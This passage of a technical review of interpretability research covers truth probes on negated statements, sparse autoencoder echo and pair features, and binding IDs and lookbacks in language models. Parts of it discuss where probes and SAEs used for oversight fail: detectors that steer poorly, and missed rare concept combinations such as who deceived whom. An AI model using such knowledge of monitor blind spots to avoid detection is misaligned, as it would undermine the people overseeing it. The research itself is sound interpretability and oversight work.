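Hedges and Sadrzadeh prove that the vector version always agrees with the original theory. But it needs eight dimensions for three individuals, about a million for 20, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. The construction is linear only because it gives every possible input its own dimension, as a lookup table gives every input its own entry.

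Grefenstette's thesis argues that it makes more sense to design the meanings of logical words by hand than to learn them from text. Language models, however, have learned to use such words from text. Their layers include nonlinear steps, so the models could in principle compute negation and quantifiers.

### Truth probes and negated statements

The best evidence on how language models handle negation comes from probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes in 2023, and Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that the probes failed on negated versions of the same statements.

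Opposites can cause a similar failure. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark trained in 2023. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. But when the training data contained only "larger than" statements, the probe was right about 7% of "smaller than" statements in a model with 13 billion parameters, and 55% in one with 70 billion. Guessing would score about 50%, so the probe on the smaller model had found something informative, but its answers were usually reversed.

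In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained such reversals with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be −1 if the statement contains "not" and +1 otherwise. Then

activation ≈ average for statements with that p + τ · t_G + τp · t_P

They call t_G the general truth direction and t_P the polarity direction. The table of sentences about Paris suggests another way to understand t_P. Since τ = m · p, τp is just m, which is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together, with or without "not". So t_P behaves like an association direction. Truth and association always agree in affirmative statements, so a probe trained on these learns a mixture of the two. If association is the stronger part of that mixture, the probe gets the answers backwards on negated statements, where truth and association always disagree.

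Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction derived from affirmative facts had an AUC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.95 on negated ones. The direction that separated true from false affirmative statements had a cosine of −0.415 with the direction that did so for negated statements. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this cosine implies that t_P was about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

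The relative strength of t_P and t_G changes from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. The probes in layers 4 to 10 got almost all negated statements wrong, while those in the middle layers worked on both kinds. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and t_G accounted for more in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage of the computation. On the association reading, the network first represents that Paris and France go together and only later incorporates "not".

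This may also affect the results of *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones, using one layer per model. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper concluded that less capable models lack a consistent truth direction, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. But for Llama-3.1-8B it used layer 12, which is in the middle of the transition, so a later layer might have given a better result. It also counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success.

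### Repairing negation by fine-tuning

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers to whether negated statements about geography were true. The measure, d′, is roughly the gap between the scores of true and false statements in standard deviations. It is 0 at chance, negative when the order is reversed, and at most 4.54 with this data. The table shows two models before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues:

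| Model | Probe trained on simple affirmative statements | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, before | −1.28 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after | 0.69 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, before | −1.43 | −0.88 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, after | 3.05 | 4.54 |

Probes trained on the negated statements scored 4.54 both before and after fine-tuning. So the correct answer was available from the start, but the two models made little use of it or gave reversed answers. Laubrock suggests that their answers followed the same association between city and country as the first probe, though he did not check this statement by statement. Two other models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answered perfectly even before fine-tuning.

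He also copied activations from the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 into the original. Replacing only the layer-12 activations at the statement's tokens closed 82% of the gap in the answers. In Apertus, the same edit never closed more than 23%, and the tokens after the statement mattered more. So, at least in OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model represented the negated statement itself, and this change affected its answers.

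Bürger and colleagues' formula resembles Hermann and colleagues' account of "not", though this comparison is an inference. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" changes the sign of τ but not of τp. Negation therefore reverses the truth part and keeps the association part, apart from a change in the average, much as Hermann and colleagues' "not" inverts the value and keeps the domain. But the formula partly guarantees this pattern, because it can fit any four averages for true and false statements with and without "not".

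A better test would be to learn a single map from affirmative to negated activations on some topics, apply it to other topics, and patch the results into the model. Suitable data exist in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), which uses 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negating word. If one map worked across topics, that would be good evidence that the model treats "not" as an operator.

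### "And", "or" and "exactly two"

"And" and "or" are easier than negation because they need only a sum and a threshold. Suppose each half of a sentence contributes +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, so the total is 2, 0 or −2. A sentence with "and" is true if the total is 2, and one with "or" is true if the total is at least 0.

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements beat chance on both "and" and "or" statements in Llama-3.1-8B, though "or" was clearly harder on three of the six topics. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that in the same model, probe accuracy on a mixture of logical forms and other facts peaked at layer 16, two layers later than on simple statements. This is possibly because processing the connectives takes extra steps.

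These results don't show that the model distinguishes "and" from "or". AUC measures only how well a probe ranks statements within one test set, so an activation that only added up the truth of the two halves would do well on each connective separately. "Paris is in France and Tokyo is in Peru" is false, but replacing "and" with "or" makes it true. To show that the model distinguishes the two connectives, a probe would have to separate such pairs with a single threshold.

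The closest thing to a test of quantifiers is a counting task by Poulis and colleagues, with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these five-city statements had an AUC of 0.82. A probe trained on two-city statements, where checking each fact separately can be enough, had an AUC of only 0.57 when tested on five-city statements. "Exactly two" is false both when the count is too low and when it is too high, so a single threshold on a sum can't separate true statements from false ones. The longer statements may also have been harder for other reasons, and the researchers didn't check whether the model itself could answer correctly. There seem to be no similar probe tests of "every", "most" and "no".

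### Quantifier scope

"Every auditor deceived a user" has two readings. Either there is one user whom all the auditors deceived, or each auditor deceived some user, possibly a different one each time. In logical notation, the quantifiers come in different orders:

- some user y: every auditor x: deceived(x, y)
- every auditor x: some user y: deceived(x, y)

Montague's grammar produces both readings by combining the parts of the sentence in different orders. A list of fillers and roles doesn't distinguish the two readings, because "every auditor" is the deceiver and "a user" the deceived in both. Among the older vector theories, Grefenstette's excludes sentences in which one quantifier falls within the scope of another, and Hedges and Sadrzadeh's gives a sentence with two quantifiers only one interpretation.

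Negation also has scope. "The model did not say that it had deceived the user" reports an omission, while "The model said that it had not deceived the user" reports a denial. The two sentences use nearly the same words and give the model the same roles, speaker and deceiver, but "not" applies to "say" in the first and to "deceived" in the second.

*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) examines how language models interpret ambiguous sentences of this kind, but there seem to be no published experiments on whether their activations represent the two readings differently. To test this, researchers could write two passages about three auditors, one in which they all deceive the same user and one in which each deceives a different user. Both passages would end with "So every auditor deceived a user." They would then copy the activations for that last sentence from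 one passage to the other and ask the model whether the auditors all deceived the same user. They would also need to rule out that the copied activations carried over only the number of users mentioned earlier.

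## Learning the parts: sparse autoencoders on composed activations

An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, which works well if the activation was already such a sum. But a network could also combine concepts with positions, roles or one another. An SAE trained on composed activations will still return a list of features, though it is less clear how that list relates to the concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas worked this out for some idealised cases. They call their predictions conjectures, which can now be partly checked against several studies from 2025 and 2026.

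### Echo features

Suppose a network has m concepts and stores an ordered pair of items as

z = x + Ay

This is the scheme with one matrix per position, except that the first item needs no matrix. Both x and y are sums of a few concept vectors v₁, …, vₘ, which are random and nearly perpendicular, and A is a random matrix. "Doctor" contributes its vector v to z when it belongs to the first item, and Av when it belongs to the second. In a space with many dimensions these two vectors are also nearly perpendicular, so neither helps to reconstruct the other. An SAE trained on z should therefore learn 2m features:

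v₁, …, vₘ, Av₁, …, Avₘ

Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three copies of every concept, and a tree could produce more.

An SAE with echo features keeps the binding, since one feature stands for a doctor in first place and another for a doctor in second place. The binding can still be lost when someone labels each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, because both sets of texts are about doctors. If both features are labeled "doctor", the readout becomes a bag of concepts.

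### Pair features

Binding by multiplication makes the number of features grow much faster. Take the tensor product of x and y and compress it with a linear map π to the width of the original vectors. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the weights of the concepts in x and y, the result is

r = π(x ⊗ y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢ ⊗ vⱼ)

Every pair of concepts now has its own vector, so an SAE could have up to m² features to learn. It would have no feature for "doctor" alone, only a separate feature for each pair that includes "doctor".

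Most pairs would also be too rare to learn. Suppose there are 10,000 concepts and each occurs in a given item with probability 1/10,000, independently of the others. Then 500 million training examples contain each concept about 50,000 times as part of x, but each of the 100 million pairs only about five times. Real concepts don't combine at random, so some pairs are common and many never occur. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for an SAE to find, while "inspiring architecture" is not. They call features that an SAE can't find for this reason "dark matter".

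Echo features are much less affected, because each copy occurs as often as its concept does in that position, and the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of positions.

### Good detectors that are poor controls

Echo features could also explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is sometimes not the best one for changing it. In Wattenberg and Viégas's hypothetical example, one layer of a transformer adds information about the previous token to each token's residual stream:

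t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

Let v be the vector for toxic content. After this layer, the stream at a toxic word contains v, and the stream at the next word contains Av. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is usually a harmless word such as "the". The probe will learn the direction Av and may predict very well whether the model is about to write something toxic.

To make the model less toxic, the researcher then subtracts Av from every token. But later layers may depend more on whether the current word is toxic than on whether the previous one was. For example, suppose the toxicity of the next word depends on

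0.9 · ⟨t′, v⟩ + 0.1 · ⟨t′, Av⟩

where the weights are invented. Subtracting Av lowers this score by about 0.1, while subtracting v would lower it by about 0.9. The best direction for control is therefore close to v, which the probe didn't find.

Echo features are only one possible cause of such gaps. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a probe can also pick up correlations that have no effect on the output.

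### Two sources of context-specific features

Some SAE features look like pairs of concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which one feature responded to prepositions in scientific or statistical texts and another to prepositions in discussions of poetry. No feature stood for English prepositions in general. Multiplicative binding would produce features like these, but an SAE trained on plain sums could also learn them, because a merged feature for two concepts that often occur together lets the SAE use one active feature instead of two.

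Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found merging of this kind. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from two text-embedding models. One of their tests used inputs that begin with the letter "a". The table shows how many of them the SAE's broad "a" feature detected, depending on the second letter:

| SAE size | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|
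| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of these inputs in place of the broad feature. Peng and colleagues wrote each narrow feature as a mixture of features from the largest SAE, and the one for "ab" was roughly 0.85 · ab + 0.36 · a. They call such mixtures molecules and their parts atoms. The broad feature returned in the largest SAE. The dip also disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features at once as the largest one. So in this case the merged features came from the SAE's limit on active features, not from how the embedding model combines concepts.

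The angles between features could help to separate the two explanations, although this test is an inference from the algebra. If "preposition in poetry" and "preposition in science" are equal mixtures of two concepts, they share the preposition vector and have a cosine of about 0.5. If they are tensor products, their cosine is the cosine for the shared preposition, which is 1, times the cosine between the two contexts, which is about 0, so the features would be nearly perpendicular. Peng and colleagues found that the features for "a" prefixes had a median cosine of 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 features and 0.008 in the largest SAE. This is consistent with mixtures that split into their parts as the SAE grows.

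### Common features first

Peng and colleagues also have a general theory of what an SAE finds. They assume that every representation is a sum of at most K features from a suitable dictionary, and that the features occur in every combination. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary describes the representations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least 2K active ones for some inputs. They also prove that if an SAE is too small to hold every feature but its limit on active features is right, the most common features are the ones it is sure to find.

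If the theory is right, a larger SAE should keep most of a smaller one's features and add rarer ones. Many researchers would have doubted this, because SAEs were known for replacing broad features with narrower ones as they grow. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features.

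These results support the prediction that SAEs miss rare features. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models, where the most common tokens each have their own SAE feature while less common tokens share features. However, neither study measured whether an SAE finds two concepts but misses their combination, as in "inspiring architecture". Peng and colleagues also studied vectors that represent whole texts, and they suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

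The theory also doesn't imply that an atom is a basic concept. An echo feature such as Av would count as an atom, because z = x + Ay is a sum in which v and Av can occur separately. If the theorem's other conditions hold, the best dictionary has to contain both v and Av, which strengthens Wattenberg and Viégas's argument. The theorem doesn't generally cover products, because pair features can't occur in every combination. For example, if x contains "tall" and "doctor" and y contains "old" and "lawyer", all four pairs appear together. These points about sums and products are inferences, since the paper doesn't discuss binding.

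### Adding products to the decoder

If activations contain products, an SAE could include them explicitly and keep its features for basic concepts. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PolySAE*, citing Smolensky's tensor products as a model. The encoder is the usual one, but the decoder adds a term for every pair of active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + (a similar term for triples)

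Here b is a constant vector, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its vector, and dᵢⱼ is an extra vector for the pair of features i and j. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to store a separate vector for each. PolySAE therefore builds all the pair vectors from a small set of shared directions, typically 64. For GPT-2 Small, this increases the number of parameters by only about 3%.

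In one example, features for "star" and "coffee" are both active at the word "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE would need a separate feature for the company, or would list "star" and "coffee" as if the text mentioned both. PolySAE can give the product of the two activations its own direction.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three types of SAE for each. They picked the single feature that best separated the classes in a text-classification task and measured how well it classified the text. PolySAE raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by about 8 points. The gain was 11.7 points on GPT-2 Small but only 3.3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four models.

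PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in three. If products made up much of an activation, an SAE that can use them should reconstruct it clearly better, so this is evidence against large multiplicative terms, at least of the kind that 64 shared directions can express. PolySAE's better classification scores may mean, as Koromilas and colleagues suggest, that the product terms absorb some of the variation between contexts and leave the individual features cleaner.

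They also tested whether the pair terms only record which features tend to occur together. The strength of a pair term had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features were active together, which suggests that the pair terms capture something more. The covariance of an ordinary SAE's features had a correlation of 0.82, but this is a weak baseline, because covariance largely measures how often two features are active together. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs for how well their joint meaning matched the two features, and 12% scored above 0.9.

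Koromilas and colleagues tested steering by adding the vectors for two features, such as "Canada" and "oil", to GPT-2's residual stream and checking whether a related word, such as "Keystone" (the pipeline), became more likely. PolySAE's vectors did better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. But the test used only dᵢ + dⱼ and left out the product vector dᵢⱼ, so it shows that PolySAE's individual features are useful for steering but doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the products.

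PolySAE's products also ignore order, so the decoder can distinguish who deceives whom only if the features already include roles, as echo features would.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

An SAE used for oversight has to work on combinations absent from its training data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial activations so that they knew the true dictionary. In the simplest version, concept 1 occurs with concept 2 during training, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never occur together. The test data contains only that missing pair, and the task is to tell whether concept 1 is strongly present. A classifier that tracks concept 2 could do well in training but would fail on the new pair.

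SAE features gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations. One possible cause was the encoder, which converts activations to features with a single fixed calculation learned from the training data. An older method, FISTA, instead runs a new search for each activation to find a few dictionary vectors that reproduce it. With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations did contain the information needed to identify the concepts.

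Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. This barely helped, because the feature vectors pointed in the wrong directions, which a better encoder cannot correct. A classical method that learns a dictionary by alternating between FISTA and small updates to the dictionary did better with up to 500 concepts, where it scored 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. But with 5,000 concepts, its vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

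The artificial activations were plain sums with no binding, so these failures arise even in the case that SAEs are designed for. The same problem should affect activations with echo features, where "the doctor deceives the lawyer" is a new combination of two familiar features. Multiplicative binding would be worse, because a new pair has a vector that the training data never contained, so even a perfect dictionary of the familiar pairs would lack it. These claims about bound activations are inferences.

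The methods differ less on activations from a real language model. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the classical method, 94.6% for an SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe. These tasks used ordinary test data, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds out combinations of natural-language concepts.

### Yellow shovels

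A simpler check is to add a word and see what happens to the features that were already active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, reason that a yellow shovel is still fully a shovel. If features simply add up, "yellow shovel" should keep the features of "shovel" and add those of "yellow". Sufficiently wide SAEs did this on artificial data made from sums of known features.

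To study language models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 series of phrases, each with one noun and up to five adjectives, and placed them in the sentence "This is a …". They recorded which SAE features were active at the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's original features, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

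They considered several explanations. Features might overlap slightly, so that adding "yellow" disturbs the reading for "shovel", but they judged this effect too small to explain the losses. A narrower feature might also replace a broader one, as in Peng and colleagues' middle-sized SAEs, but an SAE designed to prevent this lost features at similar rates. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. At the noun, most of these had faded to near zero and few had turned strongly negative, which suggests that the adjective had not actively suppressed them.

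Some of the lost features may have switched off correctly. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that many SAE features respond to short sequences of tokens, so a feature for the sequence "a shovel" shouldn't be active in "a yellow shovel". Counting features as on or off also gives a barely active feature the same weight as a strongly active one. A comparison with words that add no property, as in "This is a mere shovel", would show how much of the loss comes from a change in wording. Still, the finding makes it risky to treat an SAE's active features as a list of properties that grows with the description. The model may still represent a shovel when the "shovel" feature is inactive.

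### Do the effects of features add up?

The decoder of an ordinary SAE adds its features together, but the rest of the network is nonlinear, so the features' effects on behaviour need not add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of the 16 strongest SAE features from the activation and recorded how each removal changed the model's behaviour, such as its preference for a verb that agrees with the subject. They then fitted a formula that gives each feature one fixed effect and adds these effects up. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that the formula does not explain.

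The tests covered six behaviours in three language models. Simple addition ranked new subsets by their effect almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. A second formula, which also included an effect for each pair of features, raised this to 0.996. Ma and colleagues also replaced the 16 feature vectors with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same total. The mixtures had a higher residual in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 0.12, compared with 0.02 for the SAE's own features. So SAE features are better units for predicting combined effects than arbitrary directions.

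However, the residual can be small even when the interaction is large. Suppose two features have an effect of 1 each alone, 3 together, and 0 when both are absent. The joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate ones. But the best additive formula predicts −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75 for absent, each alone, and together, which leaves only about 5% of the variance as residual.

Additive effects are also compatible with binding in a network. If an SAE has separate features for "the model as deceiver" and "the user as deceived", their effects could add perfectly, because each feature already binds an entity to a role.

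Steering gave very different results from removal. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, added 1,024 different combinations of them, and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. Summing the vectors' individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, with a rank correlation of only 0.59. Including pair effects raised the correlation to 0.78 but still left 39% unexplained. Removal takes away part of what the network computed, whereas steering can give activations values they wouldn't normally have. That may explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different behaviours.

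These results show why it is hard to predict what several steering vectors will do together. They don't test the echo explanation of the gap between predicting and controlling, since that gap can arise even with a single vector. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) is more relevant to that gap, because it measures what activates a feature separately from what the feature changes. For example, a feature can change what later attention heads attend to without matching any recognisable input or output token. A label based only on the texts that activate such a feature would be a poor guide to steering with it.

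### Keeping the pairs and organising them

One could argue that pair features are not a problem. An overseer would want a feature for "the model as deceiver" and would gain little from having to assemble it from "model", "deceiver" and a binding rule. The SAEs that Zhang and McCoy built from tensor products had this form, with one feature for each noun in each role.

The argument is persuasive when one member of the pair is a role. With 10,000 concepts and 20 roles, there are 200,000 pairs, about one and a half times the number of features in Peng and colleagues' largest SAEs. The argument is much weaker for pairs of concepts, which could number 100 million. Training text would contain few examples of most of these pairs, and the combinations that matter for oversight may be among the rarest. A dictionary with a separate feature for each pair also gives no way to recognise a new pair from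 its parts.

A structured dictionary might make a large collection easier to use. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, designed an SAE for concepts that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog". Its encoder uses an older algorithm called matching pursuit:

1. Compare the activation with every feature vector and choose the best match.
2. Subtract that feature's contribution from the activation.
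3. Repeat with what is left, until the SAE has used its allowed number of steps.

Given 3 · animal + 1 · dog, the matching pursuit encoder would find "animal" first and then use "dog" to describe the remainder. Costa and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 20 concepts: 11 top-level concepts, three of which had three children each. Two common types of SAE mixed children with their parents. A third type, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both levels unless the siblings were very similar.

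Most of Costa and colleagues' other tests used vision models and models that match images to text. Ordinary SAEs trained on CLIP tended to learn separate features for images and captions, so one concept appeared twice, while matching pursuit found more features that responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that matching pursuit's first steps remove what is specific to images or to text, leaving a remainder that the two share.

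That wouldn't work for the echo features in Wattenberg and Viégas's example. The vectors v and Av are nearly perpendicular, so the later steps of matching pursuit would find almost nothing they share, and it would list them as two unrelated features. A hierarchy doesn't connect them either, because a doctor in first place doesn't imply a doctor in second place the way "dog" implies "animal". Researchers would need to find A to organise echo features.

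### A direct test for echo features

The evidence so far supports the prediction that SAEs miss rare features. SAEs also contain context-specific features, but nobody has shown that products in the activations cause them. There is a gap between predicting and controlling, and its cause is still unknown. Wattenberg and Viégas proposed testing for echo features by looking for a single linear map that pairs up many redundant features, which would be strong evidence for echoes. None of the 2026 studies described here looked for such a map.

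A first step, which they also recommend, is to train SAEs on artificial activations with a known A and check that the 2m features appear. For a language model, researchers could then proceed as follows:

1. Write sentences in which several hundred nouns occur both as agent and as patient, in the active and the passive, so that role and word order vary separately.
2. For each noun, find the SAE feature that best detects it as agent and the one that best detects it as patient. If these are usually the same feature, the SAE has no echoes for these roles.
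3. Using half of the nouns, fit one matrix that maps the agent features to the patient features.
4. Apply the matrix to the other nouns, and count how often the result is closest to the patient feature of the same noun.

Testing the matrix on new nouns is essential because, in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, an unrestricted matrix can map 300 linearly independent vectors exactly onto any other 300, even if the pairs are random. Restricting the matrix to rotations and reflections would make the test stricter. Researchers should also compare the result with using no matrix, because two features for "doctor" may already be similar.

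The same method would work for other duplicates, such as the separate slots for current and earlier entities that the next section describes. If a matrix passes the test, the last step is to check whether the network uses the features it connects. A researcher would replace the agent feature for "doctor" with its echo, do the reverse for "lawyer", and ask the model who deceived whom. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest making this edit at several tokens, since changing a role at a single token often failed.

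## Binding across tokens by position and reference

Most of the methods described so far pack a whole structure into one vector, but a transformer can keep the parts on separate tokens and link them by attention. If two tokens carry matching labels, the network can use one to locate the other.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the first account of such labels, which they call binding IDs. In their main task, the prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. They propose that the activations at the names and countries are sums:

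- kth person: f(person) + b(k)
- kth country: g(country) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) are the binding ID of the kth pair and don't depend on which person or country is in it. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose ID matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the IDs in LLaMA-30B. They took the activations at the first and second countries in 500 samples and averaged the differences. The countries themselves average out, which leaves an estimate of c(2) − c(1). They then added this vector to the activation at the first country and subtracted it at the second. If the account is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often it still gave the original answers:

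| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Destroying the information would have lowered accuracy to about 50%, since there were only two countries to choose from. Accuracy near zero means the model reversed the pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

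Changing the apparent positions of the activations also made little difference, so the model wasn't simply matching words that were close together. IDs transferred between tasks. On a task with three people and three countries, IDs estimated from that task gave 88% accuracy, and IDs estimated from sentences about who likes which fruit gave 80%, compared with 33% by chance. Weighted sums of IDs worked as new IDs, provided they weren't too close to each other. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the model may reserve a subspace for binding.

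The formula contains no products, so the pairs remain distinct only because each noun's ID is on that noun's own token. In the earlier example, where the model deceives the user and the auditor deceives the developer, adding the four nouns' vectors, IDs included, would not show who deceived whom. The separate tokens therefore serve the same purpose as multiplication in a tensor product, though this comparison with the older theories is an inference.

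### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that these labels vary with order of mention. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then asked about one box. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the activations at the box's name in the question varied along one direction according to the box's place in the list. They call this an ordering ID.

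Moving the activation along this direction changed the answer. For Box Z, one step turned "coffee" into "stone" and two steps turned it into "map", the third item. Three steps gave "map" again instead of the fourth item, "coat", so the steps didn't correspond exactly to the boxes.

An ordering ID records order of mention, not distance from the start of the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler words in front of the list, every box moved to a later token, but the values along the direction barely changed. If order of mention determines the label, and the model then uses the label to find the answer, their results are consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position hardly matters.

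Two tokens can have the same ordering ID without being related. Some prompts mentioned an apple and a box in separate places without connecting them, and the ordering values of items and boxes still matched almost as well as before.

A shared label also doesn't specify what the relation is. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied passages that give several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where they now live. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activation at a city encoded both the order in which the text introduced the person and the order in which it introduced the relation. Plotted along two directions, the activations formed a rough grid. If Jose is the second person and current residence is the second relation, the activation at the city where he lives belongs in cell (2, 2).

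Moving a city's activation out of its cell made the model less likely to give that city as the answer, while disturbances in random directions had little effect. A cell's two coordinates resemble a two-part role for a filler, though the parts of the role are numbers based on order rather than meanings such as "resident". In the deception example, "user" might be in the cell for the first deceiver and the first relation.

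### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses ordering IDs from the story to the answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a particular container holds. For a question about Carla and her own container, Llama-3-70B-Instruct appears to work as follows:

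1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for the characters and containers hold their ordering IDs.
2. By layers 33–38, the token "coffee" holds copies of the IDs for Carla and her container, along with its own ID as the second drink.
3. The last token of the prompt receives its own copies of the IDs for Carla and the container. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and brings back the ID for "second drink".
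4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses that ID to find the second drink and copies the word "coffee" to the last token.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In a lookback, two tokens each receive a copy of the same reference. The copy at the earlier token is the address, which is stored alongside useful information called the payload. The copy at the later token is the pointer. The pointer acts as an attention query and the address as a key, and when they match, attention carries the payload to the later token. This suits a model that reads the story before the question, because it can't work out every possible answer in advance but can label information so that it is easy to find later.

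To test step 4, the researchers copied the last token's activation into the original story from another story, in which the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", but copying it in layers 34–52 made the model answer "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. A pointer to "the first drink" should produce this result, because beer was the first drink in the original story.

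Text can also change a binding after establishing it. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies this with boxes whose contents change, and observes that a swap need not rearrange all the pairs of boxes and objects. If the model finds contents through labels, it could in principle change only which labels the boxes point to.

### Three routes to the same word

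Order of mention works well for two or three pairs, but it becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine it with two other signals:

- **Positional:** find the group at a certain place in the order, such as the second.
- **Lexical:** find the group that contains the word in the question, such as "Ann".
- **Reflexive:** follow a direct pointer to the answer's own token.

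The model needs the third because a token can't hold information about later words. After "Ann loves pie", the model can't answer "Who loves pie?" by searching for a name labelled with "pie". It has to get a pointer to "Ann" from elsewhere and then follow it.

In an ordinary prompt, all three signals lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one:

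| | Facts | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second prompt | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They ran the model on both prompts and copied the last token's activation from the second into the original, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. Each signal now predicts a different word:

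| Signal | What the copied activation points to | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | the group with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |
| No effect | – | tea |

An answer of "pie" is ambiguous, because the edit might have copied the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word that did not appear in the original prompt, such as "cod". The edit no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer, as expected if the activation held a pointer to a word missing from the original prompt. The same edit one layer later did make the model give the new word, so by then the activation held the answer itself.

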